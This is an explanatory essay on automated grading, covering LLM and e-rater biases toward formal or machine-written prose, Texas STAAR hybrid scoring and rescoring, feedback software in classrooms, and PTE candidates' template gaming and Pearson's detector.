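A neural grader has no list of named features, so researchers have to infer what it rewards from the scores it gives. Its advantage over feature-based graders was closer agreement with human raters. Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, trained seven graders on the same essays and measured this agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. On the ASAP collection, kappa was between 0.57 and 0.62 for the three feature-based graders, and between 0.70 and 0.71 for BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model. On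 a smaller collection of answers from Cambridge English exams, no grader's kappa was above 0.33.

An LLM can grade essays without scored examples if the user supplies a rubric, which describes what each score requires. The rubric names the desired qualities directly, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate proxies, because the model can still apply it differently from a person.

Kucia and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download on three collections of essays. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best. When it gave each essay a single overall score using a full rubric, its agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, was 0.60. On a collection of essays by English learners, the researchers asked for separate marks on six traits. Agreement was 0.57 for cohesion but only 0.20 for grammar, where the model's marks were about a point lower than the human marks on a five-point scale. The researchers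 suggest that human raters are more lenient about errors if the message is clear.

A developer could easily correct the average mark. For most of the models and traits in that collection, five essays were enough to detect the bias, and adding a point to everyone's grammar mark would remove most of it. But the model would still rank the same essays highest, so students would have much the same reasons to avoid errors.

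The results for length were mixed. On the American school essays, word count correlated less with the model's scores (0.47) than with the human scores (0.71). On the English learners' essays, it correlated more with the model's scores (0.33) than with the human scores (0.18). LLMs therefore do not necessarily share the older engines' preference for long essays.

The model's marks also varied less than the human marks on nearly every trait. Marks bunched together even more in some of the models tested in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026). The study used 101 Austrian school-leaving exams in German, which examiners mark from 1 (the best) to 5 with a national rubric. In one set-up, Mixtral gave every text a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 never gave a grade better than 3. At best, a model matched 32.8% of the human final grades and 40.6%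 of the marks on an individual criterion. Picking grades at random would match about 20%.

With the rubric alone, the baseline set-up got 20.8% of final grades right. Llama 3.3 70B got 30.8% right when the researchers also showed it the most similar exam that a person had already graded. The example evidently helped because the rubric didn't convey how strictly Austrian examiners apply it. The researchers conclude that such models are not accurate enough for real grading. The models would also give ambitious students little encouragement, because a grader that gives a 3 to both a good essay and an excellent one doesn't reward the extra work.

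These figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Both studies used open models from 2023 to 2025, and Kucia and colleagues excluded commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Graders designed for the task also do better. The strongest reach a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86 on school essays, according to a review of earlier research in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026).

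### Penalties for informal English

High agreement with human raters wouldn't show whether a grader favours a particular style, because they may favour it too. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested for this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* by changing an answer's style while trying to keep its content the same.

The researchers wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of every answer: one with grammar and spelling errors, one with informal language such as "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two language models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed the models to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard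 English.

The essays lost points anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Llama's penalty for informality also varied little from essay to essay. The effect size that Jadhav and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every informal essay lost between one and three points.

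In mathematics and programming, the penalties were small, and only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant. Qwen took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A model can check that x = 4 however the student words it, but the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording. Most mathematics answers also got nearly full marks in every version, which left little room for differences.

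In an ordinary writing exam, style is part of what is being tested, so a penalty for slang might be fair. Here the models failed to follow their instructions. This result depends on the researchers having kept the content of the essays the same, which is harder with an argument than with an equation. Slang can make a claim vaguer, and a human marker with the same instructions might also have deducted points for that, but no human marker graded the altered versions for comparison. Still, a loss of nearly two points out of ten seems too large for vagueness alone to explain.

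### First language

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, ran a much larger but less controlled test on real learners' writing, using 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The grader was Gemma 3, an open model from Google, which Gayed had adjusted on 480 scored essays about other topics. ETS had sorted the TOEFL essays into low, medium and high bands, and the model put 77.8% of them in the same band as ETS, with a kappa of 0.70. It did about equally well on all eight essay questions.

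Within each band, however, the model gave higher scores to native speakers of German, French, Italian or Spanish than to native speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. On a five-point scale, the European group led by 0.21 points among low-band essays and by about 0.3 in the other two bands. Among essays that ETS had rated low, the model moved 51% of the European group's up to medium, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

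The mix of languages in the 480 training essays doesn't explain this. Korean speakers wrote 56 of them and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed can't tell whether the gap is a bias, because the public data give only each essay's band, not its exact human score. The high band runs from 4 to 5, so one group's essays might cluster near 5 and another's near 4. Such differences within bands seem quite likely to explain part of the gap. ETS rated 61% of the German speakers' essays high but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', and a group that does so much better overall will probably also score higher within each band.

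Evidence that includes exact human scores suggests a smaller difference. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* reports that ETS researchers found ChatGPT scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human graders did on a six-point scale, and white, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points lower. The extra penalty for Asian American students was therefore 0.2 points.

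A change of grader can change which groups of writers benefit. On one type of GRE essay, Perelman notes, the older e-rater system scored candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, and African American candidates lower. ETS researchers thought the Chinese candidates might be reciting passages memorised at coaching schools. Perelman suspects that e-rater missed many of the mistakes Mandarin speakers make with articles but readily detected verb forms that differ from standard English.

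### Do graders favour machine-written essays?

Language models write fluent, formal prose with few errors, which is much of what these graders reward. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) for the finding that LLM-based graders rate GPT-generated text more favourably than human text, but the 2023 paper's findings are more complicated than that.

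Bevilacqua and colleagues trained their graders only on essays written by people. They then used the graders to score about 3,000 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and more than 15,000 by people, allowing for differences in length. Two of the graders, BERT and RoBERTa, scored the GPT essays 10–15% higher on average. Both are much smaller and older than today's LLMs, and they were trained on scored essays rather than given a rubric.

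The other graders scored the human essays higher than GPT-3.5's, by 10–15% for feature-based graders and 26–32% for two older kinds of neural network. But every grader scored GPT-3.5 above people on questions about a text the writer had just read, while human writers did better on average at arguments, letters and suggestions.

No human raters scored the GPT essays, so the study can't show which graders were right. BERT's and RoBERTa's scores agreed best with human scores on essays written by people, which is a reason to trust them, but they could still have been wrong about an unfamiliar kind of text.

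ETS's comparison fills this gap for e-rater. Zhong and colleagues had ten language models write 200 GRE essays each. Trained GRE raters scored all 2,000 without knowing that any came from a machine, and e-rater scored them too. It gave a higher average than the human raters for all ten models. Five of them show the range:

| Writer | Human raters | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
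| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 |

In the last row, human raters thought most of the essays by Llama 1, an early model from 2023, were seriously flawed or worse, but e-rater gave them an average just above 4, which the GRE's scoring guide describes as "adequate". E-rater also missed differences among good essays. It gave 98% of GPT-4's essays a 5, while the human raters split almost all of them evenly between 4 and 5.

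### Cleaner prose or a familiar style?

Human raters in the ETS study already gave machine-written essays any credit they deserved for having fewer errors, because the GRE rubric covers clear prose and correct grammar. The extra 0.65 points that e-rater gave GPT-4o therefore went beyond what the rubric justified. General leniency probably doesn't explain the gap, since Zhong and colleagues cite earlier research in which e-rater agreed well with people on human-written essays.

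E-rater was applying its usual formula to essays with unusually good values on the features it measures, not rewarding machine style itself. GPT-4o's words averaged 5.9 letters, compared with 5.1 in a sample of human GRE essays from 2021, and it made fewer mechanical and usage errors. Its essays also had more discourse units, an average of about 12 compared with 8, although the human writers' units were longer. A person who wrote this way would get the same bonus, although it is easier to get with a language model.

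Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, gives a similar explanation from inside ETS, where he is a director of research. Among human writers, good grammar and organisation tend to go with good reasoning, so they work reasonably well as proxies for it. A language model can produce good grammar and organisation without the reasoning. Hao denies that this makes e-rater flawed and says that generative AI has changed the assumptions behind such systems. But BABEL had already broken the same assumption in 2014. Generative AI now lets any unsupervised student do this with an essay that makes sense. Hao wants future graders to give more weight to evidence and reasoning, and to screen out AI-written essays where the rules forbid them.

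Familiarity is a more plausible explanation for graders that are language models. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on some of the same kinds of text as the GPT models, including Wikipedia and books, and Bevilacqua and colleagues found that they gave more weight to certain words that occurred only in GPT's essays. The two graders also favored GPT-4's essays less strongly than GPT-3.5's. If they were simply rewarding better writing, we would expect the reverse, since the human raters in the ETS study scored GPT-4 slightly higher.

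Inoshita and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that a language model can predict more easily. Zhong and colleagues found that AI essays had much lower perplexity than human ones, so an LLM might score machine prose higher because it is predictable. However, misspelled words are also hard to predict, so some of this difference in scores could be a fair reward for accuracy.

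To separate the two, researchers could have an LLM rephrase error-free human essays without changing the argument, then give both versions to the grader and to human raters who don't know which is which. If only the grader preferred the rephrased versions, correctness could not explain that preference. None of these studies ran this test.

Inoshita and colleagues had an LLM improve or rewrite 1,375 student essays in three different ways and reported substantial gains in quality. But they used GPT-5 to assess the essays, so the gains could partly reflect a bias toward machine prose. The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many marks such polishing might add. With its two graders, turning the informal essays back into the more formal originals would add 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 10, while correcting the essays with errors would add only 0.3 to 0.6.

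### What the scores encourage

In terms of the three pianists, e-rater scored long and rare words as a "more is better" feature. If all candidates lengthened their words to the same extent, their essays would differ as much as before. An essay can't have fewer than zero errors, so rewarding their absence pulls everyone towards correct standard English. The LLMs' penalties for informal and non-native phrasing look more like distance-to-standard scoring, with formal academic English as the standard. These penalties could narrow the range of voices in students' essays while leaving students free to argue whatever they liked.

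The tests don't show whether writers would respond this way. The TOEFL candidates wrote their essays more than 15 years before Gemma 3 existed, and the most extreme examples came from researchers trying to expose a weakness. Students have to guess what the grader rewards. One who hears about BABEL could easily conclude that a few long words will raise the score, although in ETS's experiment they usually made no difference.

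## Do schools teach writing to suit the grading machine?

Schools in Texas have strong reasons to teach writing that suits the grading software. Software has scored most written answers on the state test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), since December 2023. The results help decide every school's A–F rating, and if a school fails five years in a row, the state must either close it or appoint a board of managers. Yet Texans have argued far more about whether the scores are right than about how the software affects teaching. Classrooms that use similar software to comment on drafts offer better evidence of how students respond.

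### How Texas scores written answers

From the 2022–23 school year, Texas law capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points on the test. The Texas Education Agency redesigned the test with six to seven times as many written answers, including an essay in every grade. In 2024 students wrote about 15.8 million answers, according to *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruling in a lawsuit over the test. The agency had 21 days to grade them, and estimated that grading them all by hand would cost an extra $15–20 million a year.

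The agency instead had people score about 3,000 responses twice and used them to train an engine that predicts human scores, as The Texas Tribune reported. An agency official told the San Antonio Report that the training covers each question separately and doesn't carry over to others. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the resulting "hybrid" system. The engine scores every answer and then passes about a quarter of them to people:

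- a random 10%, as a check on the engine
- answers with unusual features, such as a lot of slang or words in another language
- answers in the lowest tenth for confidence, where the engine's score is least likely to match an expert's

If a person scores an answer, the person's score replaces the engine's. In spring 2024, about 72% of the 9.7 million scores in reading and language arts came from the engine alone.

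These rules give unusual writing some protection. The LLMs in the last section took marks off for slang, whereas the Texas engine is supposed to send writing that contains it to a person. But an original argument in ordinary words might not trigger any of the flags. If the engine wrongly gave it a low score with high confidence, only the random check could catch the mistake.

Cambium Assessment, which runs the engine, also retrains it partway through the testing period on some of that spring's human scores, then rescores everything. If students start using a formula that human scorers mark down, retraining should lower the engine's scores for it too.

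### Where the zeros came from

School superintendents first suspected the scoring engine because so many students got zeros. About 35% of test-takers got a zero on a written answer in spring 2024, according to the Star-Telegram's *More students got zeros on STAAR writing questions*. In grades 3 to 8, the number of students with a zero rose by nearly 20% in a year.

Zeros had already risen sharply the year before, when people still did the scoring. In Houston, 54% of fourth graders got a zero for writing in 2023, compared with 5% in 2021, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024). A new test was introduced between those years. An agency official explained that the old test asked questions like "how was your summer?", while the new one asks students to analyse a text.

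The scoring guide had also changed. In December 2022 only a blank answer got a zero. Under the new guide, an essay with a controlling idea can get a zero if it lacks an introduction or conclusion and has little development or organisation. This rule applies whether a person or the engine grades the essay. A teacher who drills students in introductions and conclusions may therefore be teaching to the scoring guide, and would have the same reason to do so without the software.

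Scott Marion, a testing expert whose organisation works with 35 states, told the Star-Telegram that many of them had seen more zeros, on tests graded by people as well as computers. He suspected that some students had stopped taking the questions seriously after the pandemic, but said there was little reliable data. The engine might have added to the zeros in 2024, but it can't explain the jump in 2023.

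The random check is the best evidence on the engine's own contribution, because the people who score the answers in it don't see the engine's score. In spring 2024, the engine met the agency's standards for agreement with these scorers on every question, including a limit on the difference in average scores. However, this evidence comes from a report on Cambium's own engine, and the company had retrained the engine on some of the same answers, though it kept others back for a separate test.

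### Rescoring in Dallas and elsewhere

In 2025 the Dallas school district asked the state to rescore 5,420 tests by hand, and 35% got a higher score, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). About 43% of its requests had succeeded the year before. At one Dallas high school, seven students who had failed passed after rescoring, which got some of them out of remedial English. Other districts followed. Statewide requests for reading tests rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in 2026, and the 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, according to Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026).

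These figures would look bad for almost any grader. Districts choose which essays to send and pay $50 when a score doesn't change, so they have good reason to pick essays that look underscored. The state also doesn't lower scores in a review. Suppose two careful human raters disagree on 30% of essays, and the second is as likely to score higher as lower. A second reading would then raise 15% of the scores if the district picked essays at random, and more if it picked ones that looked underscored.

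As requests multiplied, the success rate fell from about 28% partway through the 2025 reviews to about 21% in 2026. One would expect this if districts had sent their most promising cases first.

Human scorers, who score only about a quarter of all answers, had also given the original score in 42% of the cases that the state corrected in 2026. This may be because they get many of the answers that are hardest to score, but even if it isn't, the figure isn't evidence that the engine is the worse grader. The corrections affected less than 0.5% of the open-ended reading answers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), but this is weak reassurance because nobody requested a rescore for most of the others.

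The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent in, 85% came back with higher scores, and nearly 40% gained at least 4 points out of 10. The scoring guide may have magnified some small disagreements. An essay that gets a zero for ideas also gets a zero for spelling and grammar, and the reported score adds two ratings or doubles one. If a second reader awards one point for ideas and one for spelling and grammar, the reported score goes from 0 to 4. This could explain the size of the gains, but not how common they were. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted.

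A group of districts had meanwhile sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based partly on these scores. They lost in July 2025. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals noted that the districts had offered no expert testimony against automated scoring. According to the News-Journal, its chief justice also wrote that rescoring could show whether the engine and a person had disagreed, but not necessarily which was right.

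Starting with the December 2025 tests, Texas has sent more essays to a second reading by automatically rescoring an essay if the student is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). New tests will replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests* reports that the new tests would use the same hybrid scoring, so schools will still have a reason to work out what the engine scores highly.

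### Has teaching in Texas changed?

Educators have mostly made predictions about this. Duncan Klussmann, an education professor and former superintendent, told Texas Public Radio in 2024 that he didn't want a system that "moves to completely formulaic writing". He had seen that happen about 15 years earlier with the five-paragraph essay. A spokesperson for the San Antonio school district said teachers could come under pressure to teach particular phrases and formulaic structure if the engine rewarded them. Tony Perez, an English specialist in the Northside district, took the opposite view and told worried teachers that "good writing instruction is just good writing instruction".

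Some schools have changed how they prepare students for tests. The Brownsville district added automated scoring tools to its test preparation in 2024. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told the Austin Chronicle in 2026 that she makes sure her students know a machine will grade their essays. She said she thought she had used AI to score one of their practice essays so they could get feedback from "who's going to be your evaluator".

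The state's grading engine is not a chatbot, so if Walker used an ordinary chatbot, her students were learning what a different grader rewards. Districts have complained that they know too little about how the engine works. Practice with a chatbot could make essays more alike without raising anyone's score.

None of these accounts measures students' writing, but Texas could run a good test. Students took the redesigned exam with human scoring in spring 2023 and with the engine in spring 2024, so a researcher could compare how varied their essays were in each year. Children who take the exam in Spanish would be a comparison group, because people still score their answers. If the English essays became more alike after 2023 and the Spanish ones did not, the engine would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since the Spanish version covers only grades 3 to 5 and the same school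 may teach both groups.

### What students change when software comments on drafts

Feedback software responds within seconds and lets the student try again, whereas a state exam gives each student one score a year, too late to revise the essay. Researchers who observed four secondary schools using an early program of this type found that students revised more but did not write substantially more or pay more attention to content and organisation. Teachers used the program in different ways, depending largely on what they already believed about teaching writing.

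Project Topeka, a platform for American seventh and eighth graders, allowed unlimited revision. Its engine scored each draft from 1 to 4 on four qualities and suggested improvements. Greene Nolan and Vang (2023), in *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing*, analysed the scores of 3,233 students. They measured the gain from a student's first draft to the final version, and also from that first draft to the first draft on a new topic:

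| Quality | Gain after revision | Gain on a new topic, before revision |
|---|---|---|
| Support and evidence | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Claim and focus | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Organisation | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Language and style | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement disappeared when students started again on another subject. Organisation carried over best, perhaps because a student can reuse a plan more easily than a piece of evidence. Reusing plans would also be the habit most likely to make essays formulaic, but nobody compared the plans.

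These gains may not all be real improvements, because the engine that gave the advice also gave the scores, and no group of students revised without it. When 16 teachers each scored ten essays from the platform, they were generally stricter than the engine, often giving a 2 where it gave a 3. They also looked for voice, personality and whether the essay made sense as a whole, which the engine couldn't assess. A student who revised until the score stopped rising would have had no encouragement to work on these.

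Students seem to follow the advice they get. Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*, describe eRevise, a program for grades 5 to 7 developed by researchers at RAND and the University of Pittsburgh. Students read an article and write an essay about its argument, and the program gives them advice such as "Use more evidence from the article". In the first year of a Louisiana trial, which analysed essays by 143 students, the second drafts had significantly more evidence and more specific evidence. The overall score for use of evidence rose only from 2.62 to 2.72 out of 4, which could have been chance. In the second year, students whose feedback asked for more evidence did add it. When students were asked what they had learned, their answers tended to resemble the messages they had received.

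This study had no comparison group either, so some of the changes may have come from having a second try. Still, the match between the advice and the revisions is good evidence that software can steer what students change. If a whole class is told to find at least three pieces of evidence, the essays may well have three pieces each, whatever the students argue. eRevise at least directs students to the substance of an essay, unlike programs that mostly correct sentences.

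*The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing* (Ernst, 2025) tested one of those sentence-correcting programs, EasyBib Plus from the tutoring company Chegg. Ernst ran 85 editorials that students had written for an introductory college writing course through it and accepted the suggestions that seemed sensible, about 29 per essay. The average length fell slightly, from 915 words to 896. Four writing instructors then read the original and edited versions of each essay, without knowing that software was involved, and chose the better one. In the main set of 80 pairs, they preferred the edited version 24 times, or 30%.

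The instructors disagreed a good deal. Two chose the edited version 45% of the time, which is close to chance, and the other two chose it 10% and 20% of the time. All four thought the differences were superficial. Ernst suspects that the program couldn't account for genre. Some of the instructors mentioned that editorials call for a more informal tone, and general style rules may have removed some of that informality. But Ernst made the edits, not the students, who might have rejected more of them. The experiment also took place in 2019, so the result doesn't apply to feedback from today's language models.

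Earlier research that Ernst cites was more favourable. A 2015 analysis of studies in grades 1 to 8 found that feedback from computers improved writing by 0.38 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.58 for feedback from classmates and 0.87 for feedback from adults. Software might therefore help a student who would otherwise get no comments, even if a teacher's comments would help more. In the eRevise classes, essays improved more where teachers discussed the feedback with students than where teachers left students to work with the program alone.

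A Chinese government trial was much larger. Chen reported in 2018, in *China's schools are quietly using AI to mark students' essays*, that about 60,000 schools, one in four, were testing software that graded essays and recommended improvements in style, structure and theme. The software marked down paragraphs that wandered off topic. The scientists involved said it was meant to help teachers, not replace them. If Chinese students followed its recommendations as readily as the eRevise students did, one program's rules for structure could have spread across much of the country. The number of schools does not show whether students' essays became more alike.

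### The teachers' predictions of 2013

In 2013 the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), an American association, published a statement against machine scoring. It claimed, among other things, that computers favour surface features and that students can game them. Researchers have since tested these claims directly, and the experiments on e-rater in the last section largely support them for older graders.

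The association's central claim about teaching was that machine scoring "compels teachers to ignore what is most important in writing instruction". The classroom studies don't support a claim that strong. Two-thirds of the eRevise teachers said the program should reinforce their role rather than replace it, and some used its messages to start a discussion. But more than a third did not interact with students while students used it, and treated the exercise as practice for the standardized test. These studies looked at feedback on drafts, whereas the association's claim is about what teachers do when a machine's score affects their school's future, which nobody has tested in Texas.

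The association also expected teachers to set less inventive assignments, because developers program a grader for specific questions. Topeka did offer only six topics, and the Texas engine needs separate training for each question. However, none of the studies checked whether teachers' own assignments became less inventive, and LLMs that can grade a new question without scored examples have weakened the technical reason to expect this.

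Another prediction was that test-makers would design shorter writing tasks, because computers get worse at scoring as essays get longer. In Texas, though, automated scoring came with more writing. The legislature had required more written answers, and the state didn't have the money to pay people to read them all, so it turned to software. This is only one state, and many of the new answers are just a sentence or a short paragraph, but without the software Texas might have had to require less writing.

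Finally, the association warned that students would conclude their writing wasn't worth anyone's time. None of the studies measured whether they do. Walker, the Austin teacher, regrets that the state uses a machine, but said she would probably rather see the money spent on classrooms than on paying people to read the test.

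## What happened when language-test candidates learned what the machine rewards?

Candidates for the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic) memorised templates and practised speaking without pauses. When Pearson began to detect the templates, many candidates apparently switched to new ones. This is much better evidence of adaptation than anything from Texas, where students get one score a year. PTE candidates usually get their results within two days and can retake the test, and coaches are paid to work out what raises the score.

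### How a speech grader works

When a candidate reads aloud, the grader already has the text, but otherwise it first has to convert the speech into words. In both cases, it then matches each expected sound to the part of the recording where that sound should occur, a step called forced alignment.

A common way to score each sound is "goodness of pronunciation", or GOP. *Segmentation-free Goodness of Pronunciation* (2025) gives this version for neural networks:

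GOP(p) = (1/T) × Σ log P(p | oₜ)

Here p is the expected sound and T is the number of short slices of the recording that the sound occupies. A network trained on recorded speech estimates P(p | oₜ), the probability that slice t contains the expected sound.

Suppose a learner reads "think" as "sink". The "th" should take up four slices, and the network gives it probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in those slices. The learner's score is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, which is −2.3. A speaker whose "th" gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16. The best possible score is 0.

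Another version, used in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025), divides the probability of the expected sound by that of the most probable sound before taking the logarithm. If the network gives "th" 0.1 and "s" 0.8, the score is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.1. This version penalizes unusual accents less. If a speaker's "th" gets only 0.4 but no other sound gets more, the score is 0, the maximum, whereas the first version would give −0.9.

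Both versions resemble the rule that rewarded pianists for closeness to a standard, because 0 is the best possible result. The standard is whatever the network learned to predict from its training recordings.

The program also measures pace and pausing, such as words per second and the length of silences. A formula then combines these measures with pronunciation and sometimes content. Developers fit the formula to human ratings, as they do for essays. Commercial graders may differ in the details. Pearson reports correlations between human and machine scores of 0.96 for speaking and 0.88 for writing.

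A grader can agree closely with human raters without measuring everything they listen for. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) tested a score based on measures of fluency on a sample of 130. The score's correlations with the six qualities that the raters marked were all between 0.71 and 0.77. But after the researchers controlled for each speaker's overall rating, the correlation was 0.44 with fluency, −0.04 with complexity and −0.07 with comprehensibility. Fluency was therefore mostly a proxy for the other qualities, much as good grammar is for reasoning in essays, and it would be a worse proxy for candidates who had practised only fluency.

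### What the coaches taught

Pearson launched PTE Academic in 2009 for university admission and skilled migration. Software did nearly all the scoring, and people scored only the responses it flagged as anomalous. An answer got zero if it was completely off topic, unintelligible, in another language or the wrong length.

Coaches and websites responded with templates that could pass these checks. Hughes and Clesham (2024) describe one in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Pearson's own account of the problem. It is for a task in which candidates have 25 seconds to study an image and 40 seconds to talk about it. The candidate says it is a beautiful picture, then repeats "I can see", adding a colour or a number each time. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers in advance. Hughes and Clesham note that such an answer doesn't score particularly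 well.

Essay templates are more polished. One begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and leaves blanks for the topic, so candidates can use it to introduce an essay about almost anything.

Coaching also covered delivery. *Computer-based tests and machine marking*, by Richardson, Leaton Gray and colleagues, surveyed more than 400 PTE candidates in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed some candidates at length. Just over 40% of respondents had signed up for private classes or tutoring. One interviewee had been advised to use her hands less and speak "more like a robot". Two others practised leaving out pauses and fillers such as "umm". A candidate who had taken the test ten times, and now taught others, said that schools in China had analysed thousands of score reports to work out how much each task counted.

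Some candidates changed their style to suit the test. One had tried to show a diverse vocabulary in IELTS, a rival test with a human examiner for speaking, but believed fluency mattered most in PTE. Another had learned to write long, complex sentences for IELTS, but a tutor told her to write shorter phrases for PTE. Each was adapting to two different graders, so differences in ability between candidates can't explain the change.

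Coaches often gave candidates contradictory advice. Hughes and Clesham report that some told candidates to repeat only part of a sentence, since every extra word was a chance to make a mistake. Others told them to fill all the available time, even with irrelevant material. At least one of these groups was probably wrong about the scoring, but both changed how their students spoke.

It is hard to tell how much the coaching helped. A 2020 study of people who retook PTE found the largest gains in speaking, according to Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025) in *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation of the New Version*. Many of these candidates had worked on their fluency and pronunciation, often after hearing that faster speech would raise their scores. But they had also become familiar with the test, and people are more likely to retake a test after an unusually bad result, so some improvement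 was likely anyway. Zou and colleagues also interviewed ten Chinese candidates, one of whom thought someone could get a very high speaking score without being an especially strong speaker.

### Pearson's detector

In 2022 Pearson introduced software that gave each essay, image description and lecture retelling a "gaming score" from 0 to 1. Any response with a gaming score above a set threshold got a mark of zero.

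Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe Pearson's detector for templated essays in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. It compares short stretches of the essay with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, allowing for small differences. Anything that matches neither counts as the candidate's own. If 180 words of a 250-word essay match a template and another 20 repeat the question, the remaining 50 words, or 20%, count as the candidate's own. A program trained on human judgments uses such figures to estimate whether the essay relies heavily on templates.

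Partial matches are acceptable, since a good essay may well contain "in conclusion". Pearson also breaks templates into smaller pieces to catch candidates who combine several of them.

The researchers tested the detector on 106 essays it had not been trained on. It flagged 32, all of which human experts had judged to be heavily templated. But it missed 23 others that the experts had put in the same category, so it caught only 58% of the heavily templated essays. Pearson had set it to avoid false accusations.

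Hughes and Clesham report a larger check with 2,000 essays. Two human raters agreed on whether 1,530 of them were gamed. Of those, the detector flagged 16 that neither rater had flagged, and Pearson's reviewers then found substantial template text in all 16. On 1,000 spoken responses, the two raters agreed on 823, and the detector flagged none that both had cleared. These results are reassuring about clear cases but less informative about the responses on which the raters disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

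Most graders give higher scores to work that resembles good examples, but Pearson's detector penalises work that too closely resembles the templates on its list. This gives candidates a reason to write or speak differently, at least from those templates.

### People return to mark the content

Pearson announced in August 2024 that people would also mark the content of every image description and lecture retelling. The markers would see whether the software had found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the human and machine content scores differed, a senior rater would decide.

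In a trial with 998 candidates, speaking scores under the old and new systems correlated at 0.95, although the human raters didn't see the detector's findings. Most candidates' scores therefore changed little relative to one another, but a small group of template users could have lost many marks without lowering the correlation much.

Further changes took effect on 7 August 2025 (Pearson, 2025). Pearson added two speaking tasks, in which candidates respond to an everyday situation and summarise a group discussion. *PTE changes 2025* says that both people and software now mark content on seven of the test's 22 question types: the two new tasks, image descriptions, lecture retellings, essays, and summaries of written and spoken texts.

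A candidate who memorises an empty description of a picture now has to get it past a human marker. But human markers never score pronunciation or fluency, so candidates who believe that fast, unbroken speech earns marks have as much reason as before to practise it.

### Did candidates stop using templates?

A graph by Samant and colleagues shows that Pearson's template detection rate jumped each time the company released a new version of its detector, then declined until the next release. They suspected that candidates had changed templates rather than given them up. Recent responses supported this, as did social media, where influencers and forum users were discussing how "the algorithm had changed".

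A detector may flag fewer responses because fewer candidates are using templates or because it is missing more of them, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Suppose 30% of responses use templates and the detector catches 90% of those. It will flag 27% of all responses. If candidates switch to new templates and the detector catches only 40%, it will flag 12%, even though template use hasn't changed. It would also flag 12% if it still caught 90% but template use had dropped to about 13%.

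Pearson removed the percentages and dates from the graph, so outsiders can't tell how common detected templates were. Samant and colleagues do give figures for 4,000 essays that were each read twice. Both readers found some use of templates in 2,392, or 60%. But the paper doesn't explain how Pearson chose these essays. If it picked suspicious ones, the share among all candidates would be lower.

The advice to candidates improved. Online videos increasingly warned that a template alone would not earn a high score, and told candidates to address the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and check their grammar. This may have made essays more varied, because candidates wrote more of the text themselves, but many could still have been using the same template.

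The repeated rises and falls are strong evidence of adaptation. They followed changes in the scoring system, affected the feature that Pearson had targeted and coincided with new advice online. Something unrelated is unlikely to have caused the same pattern after each release. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from the company that sells the test, with the numbers removed.

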